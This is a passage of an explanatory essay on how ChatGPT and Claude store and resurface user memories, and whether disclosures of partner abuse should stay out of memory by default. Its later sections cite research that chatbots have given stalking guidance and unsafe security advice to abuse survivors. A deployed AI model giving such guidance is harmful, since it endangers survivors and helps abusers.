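# Keeping disclosures of abuse out of AI assistants' memory by default

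## How an assistant remembers what a user says

Early versions of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began every conversation with no information from earlier ones. OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 added persistent memory, which lets an assistant keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. Someone who mentions once that she is vegetarian can get meal plans without meat a month later. People also tell assistants about violence at home, and a memory feature can store that too.

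In an invented case, a woman asks an assistant which papers she should pack because her husband chokes her and she will leave for her sister's flat on the 14th. Some days later someone, possibly her husband, opens the same account on the same phone and asks for ideas for that weekend. The assistant may list museums, and it may also mention the sister's flat.

Under a default exclusion, an assistant would not save what a user says about abuse by a partner, including plans to leave, to persistent memory unless the user chose otherwise. The argument for this rule is that an abusive partner may know the user's passcode and could find the date she plans to leave and the address she is going to. The argument against it is that a survivor (a person whose partner abuses or has abused them) may come back to the assistant many times, before leaving and long after, and would have to explain her situation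 again each time. Weighing these arguments requires knowing where an assistant keeps what a user tells it.

### From a sentence to a reply

The language model, the part of an assistant that generates text, retains nothing between conversations. An assistant "remembers" when other software selects something the user said, stores it as text, retrieves it in a later chat and adds it to the model's input, where it can shape the reply. The companies' help pages describe how this process is meant to work, but give little detail on how the software selects what to store.

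A user can ask for something to be saved, or the system can save it unasked. OpenAI offered both from the start. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the first test, gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a jellyfish on the birthday card. But the early system relied on strong cues, such as the instruction "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post on the redesign of ChatGPT's memory. The newer design uses a background process to gather context that came up in passing across many past chats. Claude now writes to memory during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude already has the new date in the next conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

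The woman in the example never asks the assistant to remember anything. Under the 2024 design, her statement might not have been saved because she gave no cue to save it. Under the newer designs, it looks worth saving because it includes a relative, a place, a date and a change of plan. Anthropic's main help page on the subject, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers. Both companies also restrict what their systems save on sensitive subjects, but such a filter could exclude the choking and still allow the trip to be saved.

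The system stores a short text attached to the account, such as "User is moving to her sister's flat on the 14th". It can later update that text automatically. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once July has passed. The same kind of update to the note about the flat would turn a woman's plan to leave into a record of where she went.

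ChatGPT looks for context from memory only when that is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude's older memory system supplied its whole summary to every new conversation outside a project, which is a separate workspace with its own memory. In both systems, the model receives the remembered text along with the new message and generates its reply from both.

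The reply may state the stored fact or only reflect it, for example by suggesting things to do near the sister's flat. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search. A reply can also point back to its source. ChatGPT can list, below an answer, the past chat or saved memory that contributed to it, and Claude links to the earlier conversations it refers to. Someone who sees a remembered detail on the screen can therefore find the whole conversation it came from.

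OpenAI's published description of good memory gives some sense of what the company tunes this chain for. It names three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. One kind of test rewards the model for correctly using a fact about the user. None of the three aims covers facts that should never have entered memory. The closest they come is following an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again", which the user has to think of giving.

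### Five places where the same fact can sit

The fullest copy is in the chat history, the saved transcripts of past conversations. It holds the woman's own words about the choking, the sister's flat and the date, along with the assistant's replies. Anyone using the account can scroll through it or search it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for July 14, 2026 describe a new search function, available on every plan, that covers chats, projects, images and documents from one search box.

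A saved memory is a short note about the user that the system stores separately from the original chat. In the example, it might hold only the move, or only the fact that she has a sister nearby. It is less complete than the transcript but much easier to come across, because it appears in a list of similar notes and the assistant may bring it into a chat about something else.

The memory summary is a description of the user that the system writes and updates from chats and other sources. It might describe the woman as "going through a separation and staying with family from the middle of the month", a phrase she never used. ChatGPT's summary is a high-level view, and OpenAI says that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the page does not display one by one. Even if the summary does not mention the 14th, ChatGPT might still use that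 detail.

Chat search lets the assistant look up past conversations and use passages from them. It reads the chat history on request and keeps no copy of its own. Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that match a question and adds them to the model's input. A line in the chat shows the user that a search took place. Anthropic offers chat search on paid plans, where it is on by default, and users can turn it off separately from memory. ChatGPT's comparable setting, "Reference chat history", lets it use relevant information from past conversations.

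That separation limits what a default exclusion can do. Suppose Claude follows such a rule and writes nothing about the husband or the flat to memory. On a paid account with search switched on, someone can still type "What did we discuss about my sister?", and Claude can find the conversation and report what is in it. Free accounts don't have this search, but anyone who scrolls through the list of chats can still find the transcript. A rule that governs only what the system writes to memory therefore keeps the fact out of unrelated chats but doesn't stop someone from looking for it in past conversations.

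The last layer is the copies the company itself keeps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and may keep a copy of a temporary chat (one that stays out of history and memory) for the same period. It also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, even when a user has turned memory off. A husband who has the user's phone cannot open these logs, but they matter for other risks, such as a legal demand for the data. They also affect what a company can truthfully tell users about deletion.

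### What deleting one copy does to the others

If the woman has second thoughts the same evening and deletes the conversation, the assistant may still have the fact stored, depending on the product and, for Claude, on which version of memory the account uses.

| What she deletes | What goes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| A chat in ChatGPT | The transcript | A saved memory made from the chat |
| A saved memory in ChatGPT | The note, so that later replies cannot draw on it | The conversation it came from, and a log for up to 30 days |
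| Everything on ChatGPT's summary page, turning memory off in the same step | The remembered information on that page | All past chats |
| A chat in Claude, current memory | The transcript | The memory entries made from the chat |
| A chat in Claude, older memory | The transcript and, within 24 hours, what the summary drew from it | No trace in the memory summary |

The first row surprises people who think of a memory as part of the chat. OpenAI's 2024 announcement explained that memories develop over many interactions and that the system does not link them to specific conversations. When a user deletes a chat, the software therefore has no list of memories to delete with it. To remove a remembered fact, OpenAI now advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the fact first came up, then check the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.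 Deletions may not take effect immediately.

A user has to delete saved files separately from chats. If the assistant had made the woman a packing list and she had saved it, the list would remain after she deleted the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat does not delete it.

Claude's older system rebuilt a single summary every 24 hours from the chats that still existed, so a deleted conversation dropped out at the next update, as most people would expect. Anthropic has since moved most users to a system of individual entries, which it says remain when the conversation behind them expires or is deleted. Users can read and delete each entry separately, which was harder with one block of summary text, but they have to know the entry exists. If a woman hurriedly clears her chats before her husband comes home, any entries made from them will remain.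 Under the older system, the next update would have removed that information.

A user may clear ChatGPT's memory but keep her chats. According to OpenAI, the system may then create new memories from those chats if anyone turns memory back on. With Claude, by contrast, memory starts from scratch if the user turns it back on after a full reset.

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's view at once, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days to remove it permanently from its systems. OpenAI may keep data longer if it has been de-identified or if the law requires it. A court order has already affected how OpenAI keeps user data, and the company restated its deletion terms in a public answer to questions about the order.

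### From saved notes to continuous memory, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on February 13, 2024, and dates the launch to that April. By September, both free and paying users had memory, and ChatGPT had started showing a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something. Users who watched for the notice could know each item ChatGPT saved.

That became harder in April 2025, when ChatGPT started to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. This was the first version of the background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. Free accounts got a lighter form in June 2025 that covered only recent conversations. Claude's memory became available to business customers in September 2025, to individual subscribers in October and to free users on March 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

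Memory became more automatic in 2026. In May OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model with more personalization, at first for paying users on the web. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that this could increase both people's reliance on the product and its access to their lives. On June 4 OpenAI introduced the continuously updated memory, which automatically keeps track of the details the system rates as most important. Paying users in the United States received it first, with twice the earlier capacity. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* highlighted the extension to free accounts, which OpenAI attributed to a roughly fivefold cut in the computing power the process needs. On July 10 Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with individual entries, and on August 25 it extended the same memory to Cowork, its agent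 for longer office tasks. Memory is on by default for Claude's free and individual paid plans.

Until this autumn, an assistant usually brought up a remembered fact only after someone opened the app and typed. On September 29 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and on October 28 it began letting them text their users, in a trial for Pro subscribers in the United States. A dot uses the same memory over text as it does in the app, and it sends updates unprompted when they may be relevant. A reminder about the 14th could then arrive on the woman's phone as a text message without anyone asking for it.

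## What counts as a disclosure of abuse

An abuse disclosure is a statement from which a reader could learn that a partner abuses or has abused the user, or that she is preparing to leave him. She doesn't have to use the word "abuse" or describe any violence. Coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and restriction by which one partner dominates the other, counts even if he never hits her. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) lists 17 types of abuse that partners carry out with technology, including tracking someone, locking her out of her accounts and taking control of her money, none of which leaves an injury.

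Whether a conversation discloses abuse depends on who reads it. An abusive husband knows what he did last week, so he may infer from a single mention of a new bank account that his wife is leaving. Software has no access to that knowledge, so it could not apply a test based on it. A more workable test is whether a stranger could learn of the abuse from the whole conversation alone.

The stranger needs the whole conversation. "I'm going to my sister's on the 14th" is an ordinary sentence on its own, but in the same chat as "my husband chokes me" it is a plan to leave.

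### Health, crime and ordinary complaints

Some disclosures of abuse are also health information, as when a woman writes that her husband choked her and that it now hurts to swallow. But a system that excludes only health information from memory could still store a woman's message that her husband keeps her wages, because it reveals nothing about her health.

Crime is an equally poor basis for defining a disclosure of abuse. Someone who mentions a stolen bicycle is a victim of crime but has not disclosed abuse. If a woman says her husband reads her messages every night, whether she is a victim of crime may depend on where she lives. A police report is also a deliberate accusation, while a disclosure to an assistant may be half a sentence in a request for a packing list.

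Ordinary complaints are the hardest to separate from disclosures, because coercive control consists of acts that can look minor one at a time. "He sulks when I see my friends" is a complaint, but a reasonable rule would treat "He takes my car keys when I see my friends" as a disclosure, because it describes a restriction the user can't refuse. Many remarks fall between these two, and only repetition would show which kind they are. Software can detect that repetition only by storing the remarks, including those the rule is meant to keep out of memory.

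### What privacy laws count as sensitive

A developer might base a memory filter on the kinds of personal data that privacy laws specially protect, but the filter could miss parts of a disclosure of abuse. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits companies from processing certain kinds of data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists them: ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include being a victim or planning to move out. Article 9 may cover part of a disclosure, such as an injury, but it would not cover the wages or the sister's flat.

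Some American states go further and treat being a victim of crime as sensitive data. Nineteen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by the end of 2025, according to Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, and at least two of those laws include this category. Connecticut's law, in the General Statutes of Connecticut's *Data Privacy and Security* (2026), covers data about a person's "status as a victim of crime", a term that section 1-1k of the state's statutes defines. Oregon's, in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 646A.570 Definitions*, covers personal data that "reveals" a consumer's "status as a victim of crime". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists this category among those that Connecticut and Oregon add to the ones found in every state's law.

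How much abuse the entry covers depends on who counts as a victim. The Connecticut Office of the Victim Advocate's *Who is considered a crime victim?* explains that Section 1-1k includes anyone who suffers "direct or threatened physical, emotional or financial harm" because of a crime. This definition is broad in that it covers threats and financial harm and doesn't mention a police report or a conviction. But the harm must result from a crime, so the definition excludes controlling behaviour that isn't a crime.

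Oregon's wording seems better suited to AI memory. Its law covers data that "reveals" victim status, and its definition of personal data includes "derived data". On a plain reading, a line in a memory summary that the software inferred could count as sensitive even if the user never wrote it.

In Connecticut, a business must get a person's opt-in consent before it processes sensitive data, according to the law firm Benesch. Connecticut's definition of consent excludes accepting general terms of use, and Oregon's excludes inaction. An opt-in requirement for AI memory would work much like excluding disclosures by default. In California, by contrast, Francis notes that people can direct a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, so they have to act to get that protection. It is unclear under the Connecticut and Oregon definitions whether a woman who asks an assistant for help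 leaving an abuser has also agreed to let it remember her plan.

### Five cases near the boundary

Suppose a user writes that her wrist is swollen and she can't grip a pan. A stranger could not learn from this that anyone hurt her, so it is health information, not an abuse disclosure. If she adds that she needs something to tell the doctor about how it happened, the conversation comes close to being a disclosure. If she adds that it happened "when he lost his temper", it is one. If an assistant treated every unexplained injury as abuse, most of what it left out of memory would be falls and sports injuries.

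A user may also mention an abusive marriage that ended ten years ago. The definition includes past abuse, and the Connecticut and Oregon provisions set no time limit on being a victim. The case for exclusion is weaker here because her former husband probably can't open her phone. But a new partner might be able to, and she may not have told him about the abuse. She is also better placed to decide calmly what the assistant should remember than someone clearing her chats before her husband comes home, so a default she can change suits her reasonably well.

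Many people who describe abuse don't call it that. A user might ask how to stop annoying her husband, who checks her phone each evening and gets angry if she is late from work. A stranger could learn from this that he monitors her, so it is a disclosure. Other conversations contain no such clue. Prakash and colleagues collected questions that survivors had asked in research interviews, including "If you uninstall an app, does it still have access to your data?" Another was about resetting a password when the website sends the code to an old phone number. The meaning is clear in an interview about abuse, but in a chat window both are ordinary technical questions. No definition based on the content of the conversation could include them without including everyone else who asks the same thing.

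People who build filters can miss abuse as well. In *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Only one explicitly described the harm as such violence. They call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers failed to recognise the harm because their frameworks had no category for it. People who label training examples for a memory filter could miss abuse for the same reason.

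A user who describes controlling a partner is disclosing abuse, but as the abuser. McGlynn and colleagues report that chatbots have given users detailed guidance on stalking and surveillance. Such conversations fall outside the definition, because the exclusion is meant to protect the user from a partner who reads the memory, and here the partner is the one in danger. A developer may have other reasons not to store them. The two kinds of user are difficult to tell apart. Prakash and colleagues gathered questions from online forums and flagged 54 of the 193 in their final sample as potentially adversarial. Some of the questions they gathered appeared to come from people intending abuse, such as a request for spyware that works on a particular iPhone. A survivor asking what spyware could be on her own phone might use nearly the same words as that request.

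Someone may also describe abuse as happening to a friend. Read literally, "my friend's husband tracks her car, what should she do?" reveals nothing about the user, but she may be asking about herself. Software can't distinguish the two cases. If the assistant doesn't store a real friend's situation, the user only has to explain it again, whereas if it stores a disguised disclosure, the user's husband may find it. A cautious rule would therefore treat the question as a disclosure, even though this would sometimes be wrong.

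### A plan to leave, made of ordinary facts

In all of these cases, any evidence is in one conversation, but the evidence of a plan to leave may be spread across several. Suppose the woman from the earlier example never mentions her husband. In the first week she asks how to open an account at a new bank, and in the second she asks what children can do in her sister's city. Later she asks for help moving an appointment on the 14th because she will be away, and then for a letter about her daughter's transfer to another school. A stranger who read any one of these chats would learn nothing about abuse, but her husband could read the four notes together and learn where she is going and when.

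The legal lists barely touch these facts, and where one does, the reason has nothing to do with abuse.

| What she tells the assistant | GDPR Article 9 | Connecticut, since July 2026 | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has opened a bank account | Not listed | Listed only if she gives details that would let someone into the account | Not listed |
| Her sister's city | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
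| The date she will be away | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Her daughter's new school | Not listed | Not listed | Listed if the daughter is under 13, as a child's personal data |

Both states treat location data as sensitive only if it identifies a position to within 1,750 feet. Both also exclude the content of communications from that category. Oregon's provision covers only present and past locations, so it would not apply to where she will be on the 14th. Even her sister's full address might not qualify as sensitive. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy law FAQs for consumers* lists a home address and a financial account number as examples of ordinary personal data.

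*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants put such pieces together. In the opening example, a user gives an assistant the date of an appointment in one session and its booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Later the user asks for a packing list. If the assistant mentions counselling at the clinic on that date, it has stated something the user never told it in any one session.

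The benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. The researchers started each one from a secret (usually a service, a place and a date that belong to a particular person) and spread the clues over four or five sessions. They had three language models check every case. A case passed only if no model could connect the person with the service from any single session and at least two could recover the whole secret from the full history. When the researchers broke a link between sessions, none of the three models could recover the secret.

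In the main experiment, six existing memory systems processed the sessions in order, then passed at most five stored items to a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, along with the new task. The researchers also told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They ran each case three times and counted it as disclosed if at least two of the three answers stated the service, place and date and tied them to the right person.

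Between 5.9% and 13.9% of cases ended in disclosure, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the complete transcripts instead of stored memories, and zero when it had no history. Forgetting explains part of the gap between stored memories and transcripts. LangMem, the system with the lowest rate, passed on all three details in only about 60% of trials. But memory could also make a secret easier to state. A-Mem, the system with the highest rate, led to disclosure in 40 cases, and in 15 of them the same model did not disclose the secret when it had the full transcripts. The researchers tested seven models in all, some of them with and without extended reasoning, and every memory system led to some disclosures with every model.

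In a further test that bears directly on the four notes, Yang and colleagues took 207 cases and replaced the names and identifiers that linked one record to another, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between records. A filter that checks each note for sensitive words before saving it would miss those links, some of which may not exist yet when it runs. For example, a note about a new bank account is harmless in the first week, but by the fourth week other notes can show that it is part of a plan.

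The countermeasures tested had drawbacks or depended on information that a real assistant may lack. A stronger privacy instruction barely changed A-Mem's disclosure rate, from 13.9% to 13.2%. Masking personal details in the stored records cut the rate to zero, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. The most effective measure was a second model that checked each answer before release and removed what the recipient should not learn. It cut disclosure to zero with A-Mem and 0.3% with MemGPT, with no drop in overall task completion. But that model was given information about what each task allowed the answer to include. When a husband types on his wife's account, the assistant treats him as her, so a filter of this kind would have no basis for withholding her plans.

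These percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT or Claude would reveal a plan to leave. MemJoin's 12 categories of information include family, money, education and location, but not abuse. Its cases are synthetic, the answers came from open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and other language models graded the results without a systematic human check. The clues in MemJoin also prove the secret, because the directory entry fixes what the code means. A new account, a sister's city, a date and a school transfer would equally fit a family moving for a job. An assistant might infer less from these clues than the models did in the experiment, but the husband might work out the plan from just one.

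### What a rule can catch

A topic-based rule has software check each conversation against a list of subjects, like the lists that developers publish. If the list includes abuse by a partner, the rule could catch explicit statements, accounts of past abuse, questions asked for a friend, and descriptions of control that never use the word "abuse". A list that names only health and crime would miss many of these. If the rule keeps the whole conversation out of memory, it also keeps out the flat and the date when the user mentions them alongside the choking.

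Only a rule that relies on inference could detect a plan spread over four chats, or controlling behavior that becomes apparent only through repetition. To apply such a rule, the system would have to store the separate facts while it compared them. It might then infer that the user seems to be preparing to leave her husband, and a record of that inference would be more dangerous to her than any of the facts behind it. The first three facts might have been in memory for weeks before the fourth arrived, so the system would also have to remove them.

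A developer could avoid inference by making the topic rule very broad and never storing bank accounts, relatives' cities, travel dates or changes of school. Most people who mention these things are not escaping anyone. If one in a hundred users who mentioned both a new account and a relative's city were planning to leave an abusive partner, a rule that withheld both would keep 99 other people's plans out of memory for each person it protected. The broad rule would also exclude much of what memory is meant to store, including the trip to Singapore in OpenAI's example.

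Even a narrow rule about abuse would affect some people it was not meant for. A support worker who drafts safety plans would have to repeat the same background to the assistant each morning, and so would a novelist whose main character is leaving a violent husband. They could turn the exclusion off, but only if the assistant had told them it was leaving something out.

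## The partner who can open the account

A partner with access is an abusive partner who can use the survivor's unlocked device or signed-in account. He may know her passcode, pay for the subscription, or pick up her phone while she is in the shower. When he types a question, the assistant answers as if she had asked it.

Companies design most account security to stop strangers who have stolen a password or are trying to guess one. A code sent to the owner's phone stops a stranger because he doesn't have the phone, and an alert about a sign-in from a new device warns the owner that something is wrong. Neither helps much against a husband, who can read the code on his wife's phone and avoid the alert by using her device. He can also answer the questions that some websites ask before they reset a password, such as the name of her first pet.

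In 2018, Freed, Palmer and colleagues named this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary" in *A Stalker's Paradise*. The system has already accepted him as the user, and he does his harm through the user interface (UI), the screens and buttons that every user sees, without malicious software or technical skill. Leonie Tanczer, a lecturer in security at University College London, uses the same term for the common abuser in ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*.

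### How abusive partners get access

Freed and her co-authors worked with New York City's Mayor's Office to Combat Domestic Violence. They held 11 focus groups with 39 female survivors and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, case managers, lawyers and police officers. The participants described several ways abusers got into phones and accounts.

| How the abuser got access | Participants who described it, out of 89 |
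|---|---|
| He bought and paid for her device | 20 |
| He controlled her accounts, often through a shared phone plan | 27 |
| She had shared her passwords while the relationship was good | 28 |
| He went through her device when she wasn't looking | At least 16 |
| He got into her accounts remotely, typically by guessing a password or a security answer | 26 |

These counts show how ordinary the methods were. Participants knew of only three cases of confirmed spyware on a device, although 15 suspected it because the abuser knew things he shouldn't have. The counts aren't rates of abuse, because a social worker describing her clients and a survivor describing her own husband each count once, and all the participants came through centres that help people who have been through abuse.

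Often, a woman shared her password with her partner early on to show that she could be trusted. Later, if she had changed it or refused to give him another, he demanded it with threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house", or hurt her until she gave in.

One survivor kept a journal on her phone of the altercations with her partner. He told her the phone needed an update, took it, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. Nine survivors described an abuser finding and deleting evidence they had collected. If a woman tells an assistant what her husband did, the chat history is a similar record, and he could read or delete it in the same way.

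The study predates ChatGPT, so its participants weren't talking about AI assistants. But the passcode that opens a woman's messages also opens the assistant on the same phone, and a husband who pays for the phone or demands the password can use either. Later evidence also links other apps to abuse. KUOW's *Domestic abusers are weaponizing apps and in home devices* cites a survey by the National Network to End Domestic Violence in which half of the organisations or staff serving victims reported that offenders used phone apps to stalk survivors.

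### Why she may not be able to shut him out

Changing the passcode would keep many partners out, but her partner would know she had changed it. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar et al., 2026) explains that routine security steps such as changing a password, removing an account or resetting a device can alert an abuser, destroy evidence or provoke him to escalate.

Asking an assistant how to lock him out is also risky, because its advice can be harmful. Researchers drew 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on r/Stalking, a Reddit forum, and used them to test web search, Reddit threads and chatbots. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6% of chatbot responses contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads. All five chatbots, including two built for survivors, gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation.

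A new phone is another option, and professionals in New York told Freed's team that it was among the first things they recommended. Many survivors couldn't afford one because the abuser was the family's only earner. A case worker described a client who depended on her phone because a sick grandmother had no other number for her. The client's partner paid for the phone and could cut it off if she didn't do as he said.

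His access may also outlast the relationship. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. A woman living with her husband may have to hand over her phone on demand. Once she has left, he may still have a computer signed in to her account. Only one of the 39 survivors in the New York study reported still living with the abuser, yet participants described at least ten cases in which an abuser had given a device to a child he shared with the survivor. A social worker said that abusers used the child's phone to find out what was going on in the home.

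### Devices and accounts that a household shares

A partner may not have to demand access if the couple already share the device or the account. Some people hand over an unlocked phone several times a day, to show a photo or let someone else choose the music. If the assistant is open, the partner can see the list of the user's past chats.

A partner who shares the account may learn what she disclosed without snooping. Suppose a couple pay for one assistant account and both use it. The system may treat everything they write as coming from one person and store details about her sister's flat alongside his work schedule. When he uses the account as they agreed and asks for weekend ideas, the assistant may draw on something she told it.

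Freed and colleagues report that an abuser who held a shared phone plan often received detailed information about the survivor's calls and messages, and that survivors said they hadn't realised how much he would see when they joined. With a shared assistant account, he could read her questions in full.

On a family computer, her assistant account may stay signed in after she walks away. Her husband, a teenage son or a visiting relative could then open it without a password. She may have signed in on that computer only once, months earlier, and forgotten.

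A speaker or screen in the kitchen has no private owner. ITPro notes that manufacturers set up many newer devices for shared use, which makes them easy to misuse without complex techniques. If such a device runs an assistant that can access the assistant's memory of her, her husband could hear a remembered detail without touching her phone. He wouldn't have to ask the question himself, since everyone in the room can hear a spoken reply.

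In each of these settings, the partner may be looking for evidence against her, or he may only want a recipe. A partner looking for evidence might read her old conversations anyway, but one who only wants a recipe would not, so memory could reveal a disclosure he would otherwise not have seen.

### What is known about partners reading chats

Some people read their partners' conversations with chatbots. Haupt's TIME article *The New Relationship Minefield* (2026) reports that people are discovering painful secrets there. Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* gives two detailed accounts, neither of which involves abuse.

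In the first, Lindsey Hall's phone died while she was writing a work email, so she picked up her boyfriend's laptop. He was asleep, and he had given her the password before. She opened ChatGPT to check the email's tone and happened to see one of his conversations in the sidebar, titled "relationship issues and uncertainty". The conversation had gone on for nearly two months and contained his doubts about her looks and her past.

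The second woman, whom Bustle calls Claire, deliberately looked through her boyfriend's ChatGPT account after he became distant. She signed in with an email address and password he had shared when she helped him organise his inbox. His latest question was about how to explain the breakup. Claire didn't consider this a serious invasion of privacy, because she used ChatGPT mostly for homework and didn't think of it as a diary. He was angry and called what she had done a violation.

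*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, most of them LGBTQ+, and found that perceptions of privacy affected whether they used chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some worried about what would happen to sensitive data, while others wanted a private confidant. A survivor who sees the assistant as a confidant may tell it things she would never leave in a notebook at home.

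Each woman in Bustle's article got into the account with a password her boyfriend had shared for another reason, much as the abusers in the New York study did. Both women read saved chats and learned nothing from the assistant's memory, so their stories support only part of the concern about a default exclusion.

Research on chatbots and abuse is also ill-suited to measuring how often abusers exploit an assistant's memory. Of the 12 studies that McGlynn and colleagues found on chatbots and violence against women and girls, nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, before OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT. Six of the 12 were about a single companion chatbot, Replika. The argument that an abuser could learn of a plan to leave from an assistant's memory therefore combines separate findings: abusers search their partners' devices, people find revealing material in a partner's chats, and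 assistants also keep some of that material in memory.

### If he can read the chats anyway

Excluding disclosures from memory by default doesn't remove them from the chat history, which a partner who can open the app can usually read too. If he can, keeping a one-line note out of memory seems to protect the user very little. The rule could even harm her if she thought the assistant had kept no record and so didn't delete the chat.

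This objection applies to only some survivors. It assumes that the transcript still exists and that the partner will read it, so whether it holds depends largely on what the survivor does with her chats.

#### A survivor who deletes her chats

Suppose the woman planning to go to her sister's flat deletes that conversation the same evening and leaves the ones about recipes and work emails. Any memory the assistant made from the deleted conversation may remain. If her husband opens the account, finds nothing unusual in the history and asks for ideas for the weekend of the 14th, the assistant may mention the flat.

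The objection fails here because the partner has no transcript to read. The only copy he can still reach is in memory, and the system would not have made that copy if it excluded disclosures of abuse by default.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Few did more to protect themselves than share less or delete data, and participants were often uncertain or mistaken about how the systems handled their data, including what deletion did. They weren't recruited as survivors of abuse, but a survivor with the same beliefs could delete a chat and reasonably think she had removed everything.

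Deletion has limits that no memory rule can fix. Her husband may read the conversation before she deletes it. If he checks the account regularly, a suddenly empty history may alert him, just as a changed password might. Deleting one conversation among many is less noticeable, and a default exclusion helps her most when she can do that.

#### A survivor who uses a second device

A second device protects her only if she uses a separate account on it. If she signs in to her usual account on a computer at work, the conversation is saved in the same chat history her husband can open at home. She may be less likely to delete it, because she thinks of the work computer as safe. A police officer in the New York study described a similar problem with iPhones and advised survivors to get their own iCloud account, because a partner who shared the account would always have access to the phone.

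If she uses her usual account, a default exclusion protects her as much as it would if she had typed everything at home. How much it helps again depends on whether she deletes the transcript.

The risk can continue after she moves out. She may take her phone but leave behind a family computer that is still signed in. Her partner could then read whatever she tells the assistant from her sister's flat, including her new address if she mentions it.

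If she uses a separate account on a device her husband doesn't know about, the exclusion gives her almost no added protection, because he can't read the memory or the transcripts anyway. She might prefer the assistant to remember her situation, since she wouldn't have to explain it again and the extra risk would be small.

That holds only while the account stays hidden. At least seven survivors told Freed's team that whatever they did, the abuser got into their accounts, including new ones. If her husband found the second account, the exclusion would protect her if she had deleted her chats but do little otherwise.

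#### A survivor who deletes nothing

The objection is strongest here, because a husband who suspects that his wife is leaving can pick up her unlocked phone and read everything she wrote. He can do this faster by searching for her sister's name. At least 16 participants in the New York study described abusers who went through a partner's device in this way, and a rule that covered only memory would have made almost no difference to those women.

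A smaller benefit of keeping disclosures out of memory is that it slows down a partner who has the phone for two minutes, though it doesn't stop him. A memory summary can condense months of conversation into a few lines, which he could read more easily than the transcripts. Without a summary of the abuse, he would need to know what to search for or which conversation to open.

The other concerns a partner who isn't searching. A husband who shares the account and asks only for a dinner recipe may suspect nothing. If the assistant mentions the flat, he has a reason to start reading the history. Keeping the disclosure out of memory by default would prevent that, even with every transcript still in the account. How often this would happen is unknown and depends partly on how readily an assistant uses remembered facts in unrelated replies.

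Lindsey Hall's experience makes this kind of accidental discovery plausible, but it also shows that a memory rule might do little to prevent it. She was trying to check an email when she saw the title of a saved chat and read on. Keeping her boyfriend's doubts out of memory would not have changed that title. A developer who wanted to protect a survivor from a partner's casual glance would also have to consider chat titles, because an assistant could keep her plan out of memory and still display it in the sidebar.

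Deleting a disclosure or keeping it out of memory would not stop some abusers from seeing it. Spyware that records the screen can capture a message as she types it, and a man standing behind her can read it over her shoulder. In those cases she can have the conversation safely only on a device and an account he can't reach.

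## How a remembered fact returns in a later reply

Resurfacing is when a remembered fact appears in a reply or other output without the user asking for it. Suppose the woman who plans to leave on the 14th is sitting beside her husband, who can see her phone. The 14th is this Saturday. She types "Any ideas for this weekend?" The assistant's memory contains the note "User is moving to her sister's flat on the 14th". She hasn't mentioned her sister in this chat, and she may not know that the note exists.

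### Open mentions, hints and direct answers

In an open mention, the assistant might begin, "Since you're moving to your sister's on Saturday, you could look for something near her flat." By the time she can tell the assistant never to bring up the move again, her husband has read the reply and understood it.

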